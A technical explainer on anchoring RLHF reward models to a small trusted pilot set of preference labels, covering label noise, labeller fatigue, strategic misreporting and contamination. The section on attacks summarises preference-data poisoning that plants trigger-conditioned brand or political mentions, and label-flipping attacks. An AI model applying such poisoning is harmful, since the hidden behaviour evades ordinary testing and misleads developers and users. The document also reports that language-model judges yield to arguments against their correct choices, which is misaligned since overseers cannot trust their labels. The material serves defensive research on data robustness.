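# Anchoring a reward model to trusted early labels to limit the effect of contaminated later labels

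## Learning a reward from comparisons collected in two phases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any output, with higher scores for outputs people would like more. The system is then trained to produce outputs with high scores. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and remains one of several stages that a language model goes through after its initial training on text.

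A systematic error in the comparisons becomes an error in the reward model, and later training then pushes the system towards whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. Developers rarely collect all their comparisons at once. They collect some, train on them and then collect more, so early and late labels can differ in how trustworthy they are. Anchoring uses a small, carefully collected early set to limit how much later, less certain labels can change the reward.

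### From judgements to a reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather human preferences and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The language model being trained in this step is called the policy.

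The best-known early account of the second step is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. They therefore processed all the comparisons for a prompt together. A raw count of comparisons can thus overstate how much independent evidence a dataset holds, which matters when deciding how large a trusted set has to be.

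Other teams show labellers two responses at a time and ask how strongly they prefer one, on a five- or eight-point scale. But Lambert notes that teams commonly reduce this rating to a binary preference before fitting the reward model.

To get from such signals to numbers, one needs an assumption about how preferences produce labels. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2 and a reward r, it sets

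P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here, it converts the reward gap into the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) = 1 / 1.427, or about 70%, and a gap of −0.85 gives about 30%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

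One way to derive the logistic formula is to assume that each response has a hidden value, which a person perceives with some random error before picking the response that looks better. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model therefore allows for people contradicting themselves and each other, but not for people consistently favoring the worse response.

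Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. For n comparisons, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each, this amounts to minimising the logistic loss

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts its parameters to lower this loss. At a gap of 0.85, a label that agrees with the reward adds 0.36 to the loss and a label that disagrees adds 1.20. Each agreeing label raises the gap with a gradient of size 0.30, the probability the model gave to the other outcome, and each disagreeing label lowers it with a gradient of size 0.70. These effects balance when 70% of labels agree. More generally, given enough labels on a pair and a flexible enough model, the fitted gap reproduces the observed rate of preference. This is desirable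 when labels are honest, but it also lets contaminated labels shift the gap by changing that rate.

### Why only reward gaps matter

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same question at 2.00 and 1.15. Add 10 to both and the scores become 12.00 and 11.15. The gap is still 0.85, the predicted preference is still 70%, and no comparison between answers to that question could tell the two reward models apart. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

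r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality, because its zero point is arbitrary for every prompt. The labels do constrain the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward would widen the gap from 0.85 to 1.70 and raise the predicted preference from 70% to 85%.

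The anchor should preserve the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, since those gaps are what the pilot can estimate. Two reward models may give the same responses very different scores and still agree about every preference, so a penalty on differences in raw scores could be large even when the models agree. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but leaves the separate constant for each prompt undetermined.

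### Training the policy on the reward

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward would soon find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Writing π for the policy and π0 for the starting model, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the starting model's, and β sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the charge: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output.

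This objective has an exact solution. For any two responses to a prompt, the best policy satisfies

π(y1) / π(y2) = [π0(y1) / π0(y2)] × e^(reward gap / β).

The best policy takes the starting model's odds between the two responses and adjusts them according to the difference in reward. The constants c(x) cancel again, so rewards that differ only by c(x) give the same best policy and the same predicted preferences.

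Developers can then repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on responses from the improved policy, refitting the reward and training the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### A trusted pilot and later data

The comparisons are collected in two phases. The first n0, called the pilot, come from people the designer has good reason to trust, working under conditions the designer controls. The next n1 are the later data. A share ε of them may be corrupt, and no one knows which. With 1,000 comparisons in the pilot and 9,000 in the later data, the pilot fraction is 10%. If ε is 0.2, up to 1,800 of the later labels may be corrupt.

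Early labels can be less trustworthy than later ones. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, in which the first weeks are for calibration and teams expect to discard more early data than late data. A pilot worth anchoring to would have to start after calibration or consist of labels that someone has checked.

The share ε comes from ε-contamination, a standard definition in robust statistics. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026), an attacker inspects a dataset of N comparisons and may change the responses and labels in up to εN of them in any way. The attacker represents the worst case, so the definition also covers errors caused by careless labellers or confusing interfaces, as long as they affect no more than εN comparisons.

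Mandal and colleagues allow the corruption to be anywhere in the dataset, so their method has to identify it from the data alone. It fits the reward to whichever (1 − ε) share of the comparisons it can explain best and ignores the rest. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) similarly removes a chosen number of comparisons, those with the largest influence on training. Both approaches work only if the bad labels stand out. If every later labeller follows the same mistaken guideline, ε is 1, so the bad labels don't stand out and there are no clean comparisons for trimming to keep. Unlike these approaches, a method for the two-phase setting can use knowledge from outside the suspect data that a particular set of n0 comparisons is clean.

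### Noise averages out and contamination does not

Random noise is the chance variation that remains when labellers report their genuine preferences. If the first response in a pair leads by a gap of 0.85, about three in ten careful labellers will still pick the second by chance. Systematic contamination changes the underlying rate. Suppose that one in five later labels for this pair comes from a corrupt source that always favours the second response. The first response then wins 0.8 × 70% = 56% of the time. Minimising the logistic loss gives the gap that matches this rate, which is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The contamination bias is the shortfall, 0.85 − 0.24 = 0.61.

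The random part of the error, by contrast, has a typical size of about 1 / √(n p (1 − p)) for a pair with n labels and a preference rate p, so a hundred times more labels make it ten times smaller.

| Later labels on the pair | Typical random error in the gap | Contamination bias in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | −0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | −0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | −0.61 |

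With a million labels, the estimate is extremely precise, but its error is as large as before. If the corrupt share rises above about 29%, the first response wins less than half the time and the reward ranks the pair backwards. Real datasets don't have thousands of labels for one pair, but a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, so it can average out noise with few labels on each. Pooling also spreads consistent errors to pairs that no corrupt labeller saw.

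Accidental mislabelling falls between the two. If labellers hit the wrong button at random 10% of the time, the 70% becomes 66% and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, so it is strictly a bias too. But it shrinks every gap towards zero and preserves the ranking of responses as long as fewer than half the labels flip, which makes it less dangerous than contamination that pushes labels in a particular direction.

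Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on training models to summarise text in which leaving out labels that people had marked as low-confidence generally did not help the reward model. One would expect this if those labels were mostly noisy, since a noisy label still carries a little information. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, roughly the rate for two people who each independently pick the better response 84% of the time. But agreement is a poorer guide to label quality, because people who share a bias also agree more often. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a finding that people judging language models tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Labellers who share this tendency could agree often while choosing the less factual answer.

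### The anchor and the policy penalty

Anchoring fits a reward to the pilot alone, freezes it as the reference, and then fits the final reward to the later data with a penalty for moving its reward gaps away from the reference. Later labels can still change the reward, but the penalty grows as they pull a gap further from its pilot value. Where the later labels agree with the pilot, the penalty is close to zero and the extra data make the estimate more precise. Where they consistently disagree, the reward moves only part of the way toward them. However, a small pilot has a large random error, and the anchor ties the final reward to that error as well as to what the pilot got right. The anchor also resists honest later labels that correct the pilot, because corrections and corruption can be indistinguishable from the labels alone.

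The anchor limits how much the reward can change, whereas the drift penalty that developers apply later, when they train the policy on the finished reward, limits how the policy responds to that reward. The two are easy to confuse, especially because the literature usually calls the policy's starting model the "reference policy". Suppose that 40% of the later labels on the pair above are corrupt, which moves the fitted gap from 0.85 to −0.32. With a drift penalty of strength β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(−3.2), cutting them to about a twenty-fifth. At β = 1, it cuts them only to about three quarters. The stronger penalty reduces the harm, but the policy still moves in the wrong direction, and the same setting would have limited its response to a correct reward just as much. An anchor strong enough to bring the gap back above zero would make the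 policy favor the better response.

The anchor cannot replace the policy penalty either. Even a reward fitted to clean labels is unreliable for responses unlike any that people compared, and training without the penalty would push the policy toward such responses. The anchor and the penalty apply to different training steps, so a developer can use both. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the penalty on the policy, while most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

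Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so anchoring the policy also anchors the reward. The policy implies a reward in which the gap between two responses is β times the change in their log-odds since the start of training. A policy that hasn't moved implies a gap of zero for every pair. Keeping the policy near the starting model therefore anchors the reward to indifference between responses, whereas a pilot would anchor it to what trusted people preferred.

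## How labels collected after the pilot go wrong

Anchoring makes sense only if the pilot labels are cleaner than the later ones, which depends on why the later ones go wrong. Labellers may tire, lose interest, or misreport to steer the result. Someone outside the labelling team may also change the data, maliciously or by accident. Collecting the pilot early helps a lot against some of these causes but hardly at all against others.

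### Labellers who tire, disengage or change state

CIFAR-10H is a set of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, each of whom sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tracks individual workers through a session, which is possible because the dataset records each worker's answers in order. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate. Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy for a stretch in the middle and then recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the drops. These are not preference labels, but each picture has a right answer, so a decline in accuracy is easy to see.

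Such declines were rare. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. But nine of them passed the dataset's attention checks. Worker 54 improved over the first few pictures, so their very first labels were not their best.

Labelling projects usually last weeks, and the evidence about them is less clear. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were answering without much thought. But the best predictor of agreement was how close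 together in time they labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches ran into university deadlines, and the labellers, who were students, spread them over more days, so it is hard to separate the effect of tiredness from that of scheduling.

There is little direct evidence on preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality in side-by-side comparisons fell by 0.03 to 0.08 per hour, depending on the rating format, but each format had only five labellers.

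The harm to the reward depends on how labellers choose when they stop reading the responses. In the pair from the previous section, careful labellers prefer the first response 70% of the time and the gap is 0.85. Suppose labellers stop reading for the last 40% of their work. If they then click at random, the first response wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.49. If they instead always pick the longer response, and the second is longer, the first wins only 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the time. The gap becomes −0.32, which reverses the ranking.

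Working conditions could create a shared shift of this kind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If a share f of labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises the rate at which they prefer such responses by δ, the overall rate rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, preference for the validating response in an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%, a gap of 0.12 in log-odds. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift. Shared conditions also make labels less informative. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 labellers working in groups of 200 provide only as much evidence as 48 independent labellers would.

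All of these numbers are illustrations. The paper offers a framework for auditing models and a plan for a first study, which has no results yet. That study would take three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented language model, and check whether certain measures of their text, such as how early a response validates the user, are reliable. It would not test human labellers under strain, so even a complete success would not show whether strain changes preference labels.

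Pilot labels can have these problems too. Fatigue within a session starts afresh every day, so even the first week of a project produces plenty of labels from tired people. A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the pilot's sessions short, which is practical for 1,000 comparisons but much less so for 100,000. Strain that builds up over weeks is a better reason to trust early labels. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may rotate between labelling harmful content and ranking responses. In that case, some could arrive at the pilot already strained.

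### Labellers who misreport to steer the result

Suppose that five people each label the same pair of responses many times. Four of them slightly prefer the second response and pick the first 45% of the time. The fifth slightly prefers the first and would honestly pick it 60% of the time. In the pooled labels, the first response wins 48% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the second higher. If the fifth person instead picks the first response every time, it wins 56% and the ranking flips. This person has exaggerated a real preference, and because they always pick the response they prefer, they look more consistent than the honest labellers.

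In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, and they prove that several existing methods are not. For one of these, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. With enough data, the policy's average value to the labellers is close to zero, although another policy would give them close to the maximum.

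The result depends on the narrow assumptions that each labeller's reward is a linear function of known features and that all comparisons are fixed before training starts. It is also a worst-case result, so the proof shows that a disastrous example exists but not how often real labelling projects resemble it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average value. Their proof turns the problem into an election and applies a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They also offer a method based on medians that leaves labellers only a small incentive to lie, but it needs further assumptions about which policies are available.

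Labellers can exaggerate because honest labels vary randomly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labellers can misreport only which response they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. In the example above, if everyone always picked their favourite, the four would outvote the fifth and exaggeration would achieve nothing. This case is idealised, since real labellers contradict themselves.

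A labeller who wants to steer the model can start with the first comparison, so labels aren't trustworthy just because they were collected early. Anchoring also makes the pilot a better target. Someone who supplies 100 comparisons provides 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but 10% of a pilot of 1,000, and anchoring then makes it harder for later labels to correct their influence. The developer would have to pick pilot labellers with no stake in the outcome, or avoid telling labellers which labels belong to the pilot.

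The premise that early labels are more trustworthy than later ones is much stronger when different people provide the labels in each phase. For example, a company might start with contractors and later learn from its users' choices. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible with ordinary anonymous users. Contractors can also be biased, but the developer can test them.

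### Attacks and faults in the pipeline

The largest measured effects come from deliberate poisoning. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models with attacks meant to make a model mention a particular brand or political topic. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons raised the rate of such mentions, averaged over four targets, by 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model. The change appeared only in circumstances the attacker had chosen. Otherwise most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

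Larger models were not reliably safer. The average effect rose from 8 points to 78 between the 0.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, but it fell from 67 to 12 between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These numbers do not apply directly to anchoring, because Fu and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimisation rather than fitting a separate reward model, and their attacker could alter responses as well as labels.

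An attacker who can only flip labels has less power but still some influence. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) finds that such an attacker can save the most flips when the reward model uses few features relative to the number of comparisons. Pooling similar comparisons, which helps a reward model resist noise, therefore also helps the attacker.

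Accidents can also corrupt labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose ratings come from a language model. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

If a breach happens after the pilot, the pilot labels stay clean as long as the developer has kept a copy out of the attacker's reach. A bug that exists from the start contaminates them too. A pilot of 1,000 comparisons is small enough for a person to read through, but an attacker who gets in early needs to alter only 30 comparisons to contaminate 3% of it.

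### People do not notice when their choice changes

Wu tested whether labellers would notice if a platform recorded the wrong choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from an AI assistant. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the response that the person had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Psychologists call a failure to notice such a switch choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

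Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went unnoticed. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their switches. In 42 cases, people defended the switched response using details found only in that response. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a response that described Lucifer as a planet.

The experiment shows that people are poor at checking the record of their own choices. The participants may still have had real preferences, since in 69 cases the justification fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though they raised no objection. The page displayed only one of the two responses, which may have made checking harder, and professional labellers might do better. Even so, it is safer to verify a pilot by asking labellers to compare the responses again, without showing their old answers,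 than by asking them to confirm what was recorded.

Language models used in place of people have a different weakness, which is that they often give in to arguments against their choices. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected, nine went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when Wu described the choice correctly and argued for the other response, the median model yielded 91% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

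### How much corruption it takes, and what reveals it

Wu's last experiment measured the effect of wrong labels on reward models. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of these comparisons and trained two kinds of reward model, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu left the 8,552 test comparisons unchanged.

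Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, the reward gap between the preferred response and the other one. Gemma's average margin halved when 32.6% were swapped. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the model ranks the same way as the labels, changed much less.

| Training labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
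|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Much of this follows from the logistic formula. Like the accidental mislabelling described earlier, random swaps shrink the gaps between scores but preserve the ranking, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. If people prefer one response in a pair 70% of the time, swapping about 24% of the labels would halve the fitted gap, and no pair would need more than 25% swapped to halve it. The measured values lie on either side of this range, so the details of the models and their training must also matter. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but a comparison of two models that differ in both size and design can't establish this.

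The reversed rankings in the last column of the table are more worrying than the shrinking margin. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 11% of test pairs but lost less than one point of accuracy, so nearly as many pairs must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would probably disagree on some pairs too, so corruption may not explain all of the 11%.

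The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed 40% of its rankings, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the largest margins. This is a concern because we would expect real mistakes to be concentrated in close comparisons.

To test whether any of this affects a policy, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response each reward model scored highest, and scored the selections with the clean reward model. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption grew and disappeared at 50% swapped, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores for their selections still rose as the number of responses increased. Under any scoring rule, the highest of 64 scores will be at least as high as the highest of 32,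 so a developer cannot use the reward model's own scores to find out whether it is corrupt.

A better test is to compare models trained on clean labels with models trained on corrupted ones. Wu compared five of each and could reliably detect even 10% corruption, but developers normally have no clean labels to compare against. A pilot would provide some, which makes it useful even without anchoring, but a small pilot gives an imprecise test. Accuracy measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, more than the 0.9-point drop in the table. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that testing on later data instead can be misleading. If the same labellers produce the training and test labels, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well.

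### How noisy existing datasets are

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise often exceeds 20% in real preference datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error-finding tool on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the entries in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Nobody verified that the flagged entries were errors. UltraFeedback, the dataset that had the scoring bug, may also contain more errors than the tool flagged, since a tool that looks for inconsistent labels can miss consistent mistakes.

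Estimates for a single dataset also vary widely. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF labels about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. If researchers and labellers erred independently and equally often, the same agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 25%. The tool's estimate of 39% is higher than both. None of these figures measures contamination, since honest disagreement also makes labels look wrong.

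### Errors that are present from the first label

Some labelling errors occur before the later phase. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. One labeller saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the assistant, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In the first dataset, the same labeller's ratings differed by at least 15 points on 20% of identical or nearly identical items. In the second, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure for similar prompts was 36%.

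These inconsistencies do not seem to average out as random ones would. The less consistent half of the labellers in the second dataset rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings could come from the scale itself, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent. It is also unknown whether removing inconsistent labellers gives a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They are concerned about questions of value, where people may form an opinion only when asked.

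Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in people's answers, so a developer cannot screen for it when recruiting labellers for a pilot. The developer can repeat some comparisons within the pilot and see whether people give the same answer. But repetition will not detect a consistent misunderstanding of the task, for instance if labellers all take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designer also meant "kind".

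The designer can also shift the labels by changing what labellers believe about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Pilot labellers who expect a weak model may therefore give different labels from later labellers who have seen a strong one, even if both groups are sincere. Anchoring to the pilot labels would resist this change regardless of which group understood the model better.

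Early labels are thus plausibly clean when the later errors come from something that hasn't happened yet, such as a breach, a switch to anonymous users or months of accumulated strain. They are not clean when the source of error is already present in the guidelines, the software, the labellers' motives or the responses that the model gives them to compare. In those cases, collecting labels early doesn't help, and only the developer's own checks can make the pilot labels trustworthy.

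## Estimating the reference reward from the pilot

The developer fits the reference reward, r_ref, to the n0 pilot comparisons with the usual logistic loss for reward models. Because the pilot is small, the developer must guard against extreme rewards and estimate the error in the fit. The developer also needs good reason to trust the pilot.

### Fitting a reward to few labels

If labellers compare two responses five times and pick the first every time, widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, points out that five wins do not justify predicting that the second response will never win. More generally, Bradley–Terry estimates are finite only if every group of items both beats and loses to items outside the group (Ford, 1957). Most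 pilots fail this condition because each prompt has its own responses and labellers usually compare a given pair only once, so the winner has never lost.

A reward model with billions of parameters can come close to setting each gap separately on 1,000 comparisons, even though it scores all responses with the same parameters. According to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024), training pushes the gaps wider because the loss treats each label as a certain preference, and only an infinite gap makes a preference certain. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the result as a common failure, in which predicted preferences converge to 100%. Anchoring to such a reference would hold the final reward to greatly exaggerated gaps.

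Mild regularisation prevents this. One of Glickman's versions adds a fraction δ of a win and of a loss to each pair. With δ = 0.5, the gaps change as follows.

| Wins for the first response | Gap without regularisation | Gap with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 1.10 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 2.40 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For small gaps, this is nearly the same as adding δ/4 times the squared gap to the total loss. The penalty depends only on gaps, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect it. But it pulls every gap towards zero, so a heavy penalty would make r_ref understate the pilot labellers' preferences.

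A developer can choose δ by deciding how likely the winner of a single comparison should be to win again. A probability of 75% gives δ = 0.5, and 99% gives δ = 1/98. Alternatively, the developer can fit the reward to part of the pilot and keep the δ that best predicts the rest. Glickman warns that very small or one-sided samples may not contain enough information to choose δ this way, and advises making the held-out part match the prediction task. For a reward model, that would mean holding out all the comparisons for a prompt together.

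### How precise the reference is

The standard measure of precision is the Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the observed labels changes as the parameters change. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If d_i is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and p_i is the probability that a labeller prefers the first, then

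I = Σ p_i (1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

With enough labels, the inverse of I is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. If the pilot compares a single pair n0 times, the estimated gap has a variance of 1 / (n0 · p(1 − p)), the square of the typical random error given in the first section. With n0 = 100 and p = 0.7, the variance is 1 / (100 × 0.21) = 0.048 and the standard error is 0.22. The estimated gap of 0.85 then has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 1.28, which corresponds to preference rates between 60% and 78%. The standard error is large, but much smaller than the contamination bias of 0.61 in the first section's example.

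The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p = 0.5, so close comparisons are the most informative. At p = 0.95, the same 100 labels would give a standard error of 0.46. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The best comparisons are fairly close and differ in a wide variety of features.

For a neural network, Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer, treating the output of the earlier layers as fixed features. They tested eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, using two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods based on classical experimental design did best. This is good evidence that the formula helps to pick informative pairs, but weaker evidence that the resulting standard errors are right, since the features themselves come from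 training and may be wrong.

A developer with a sparse pilot should also expect the true uncertainty to be larger than the formula suggests. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) simulated comparisons among 100 items. When each pair had only a 10% chance of being compared, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap far less than 95% of the time.

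### Distinctions that the pilot barely covers

A pilot may provide good estimates of some parts of the reward and very poor estimates of others. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 pilot pairs differ only in accuracy and 10 differ only in warmth, by one unit each, and that all the pairs are nearly evenly matched. The standard error is then 0.06 for the weight on accuracy and 0.63 for the weight on warmth. An anchor of uniform strength would pull both weights equally strongly towards their pilot estimates. Even if the later data contained 900 uncontaminated comparisons about warmth, enough to estimate its weight about as precisely as the pilot estimated the weight on accuracy, the anchor would still pull the warmth weight towards a pilot estimate that is mostly noise.

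When the pilot has no comparisons about warmth, the regularised fit gives warmth a weight of zero. The zero reflects missing data, but it looks like a finding that people do not care about warmth. A sensible anchor would be weak wherever the pilot has little information.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a more general result of this kind. For a reward with d known features and n comparisons, it bounds the error by a constant times √(d/n), plus a small term that depends on the desired confidence. But the bound covers only the typical error in the reward gaps between responses that people compared, so the error can be larger for gaps that depend on features that rarely differed between the compared responses.

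This matters because training pushes the policy toward responses with high estimated rewards, even where the estimates are wrong. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. A pessimistic method, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The example is a worst case, but the same thing could happen to a policy trained on r_ref. Anchoring does not help, because it doesn't correct errors the fixed reference makes about rarely compared responses.

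A developer might supplement a small pilot with labels from a language model calibrated against the trusted human labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of pairs can make that calibration inaccurate. Suppose the model overstates people's preference for longer answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and understates it by 10 points on everything else. In a calibration set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If the developer then selects informative pairs and 80% of them are coding questions, the average error is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of length.

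Du and colleagues estimate the model's bias together with the human reward, and choose pairs that distinguish between the two. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and across 17 language-model judges, this reduced the loss from an imperfect policy by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. The method can remove only biases whose form the developer has included in the statistical model, so adding machine labels makes the pilot larger but also more dependent on assumptions.

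### Checking the people who label

Researchers usually justify trusting a pilot's labels by screening the labellers and testing them throughout. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), for example, each batch of 30 posts included three items that told participants which label to select, and the researchers discarded the batch if a participant failed two of them. They also banned AI use, blocked browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text.

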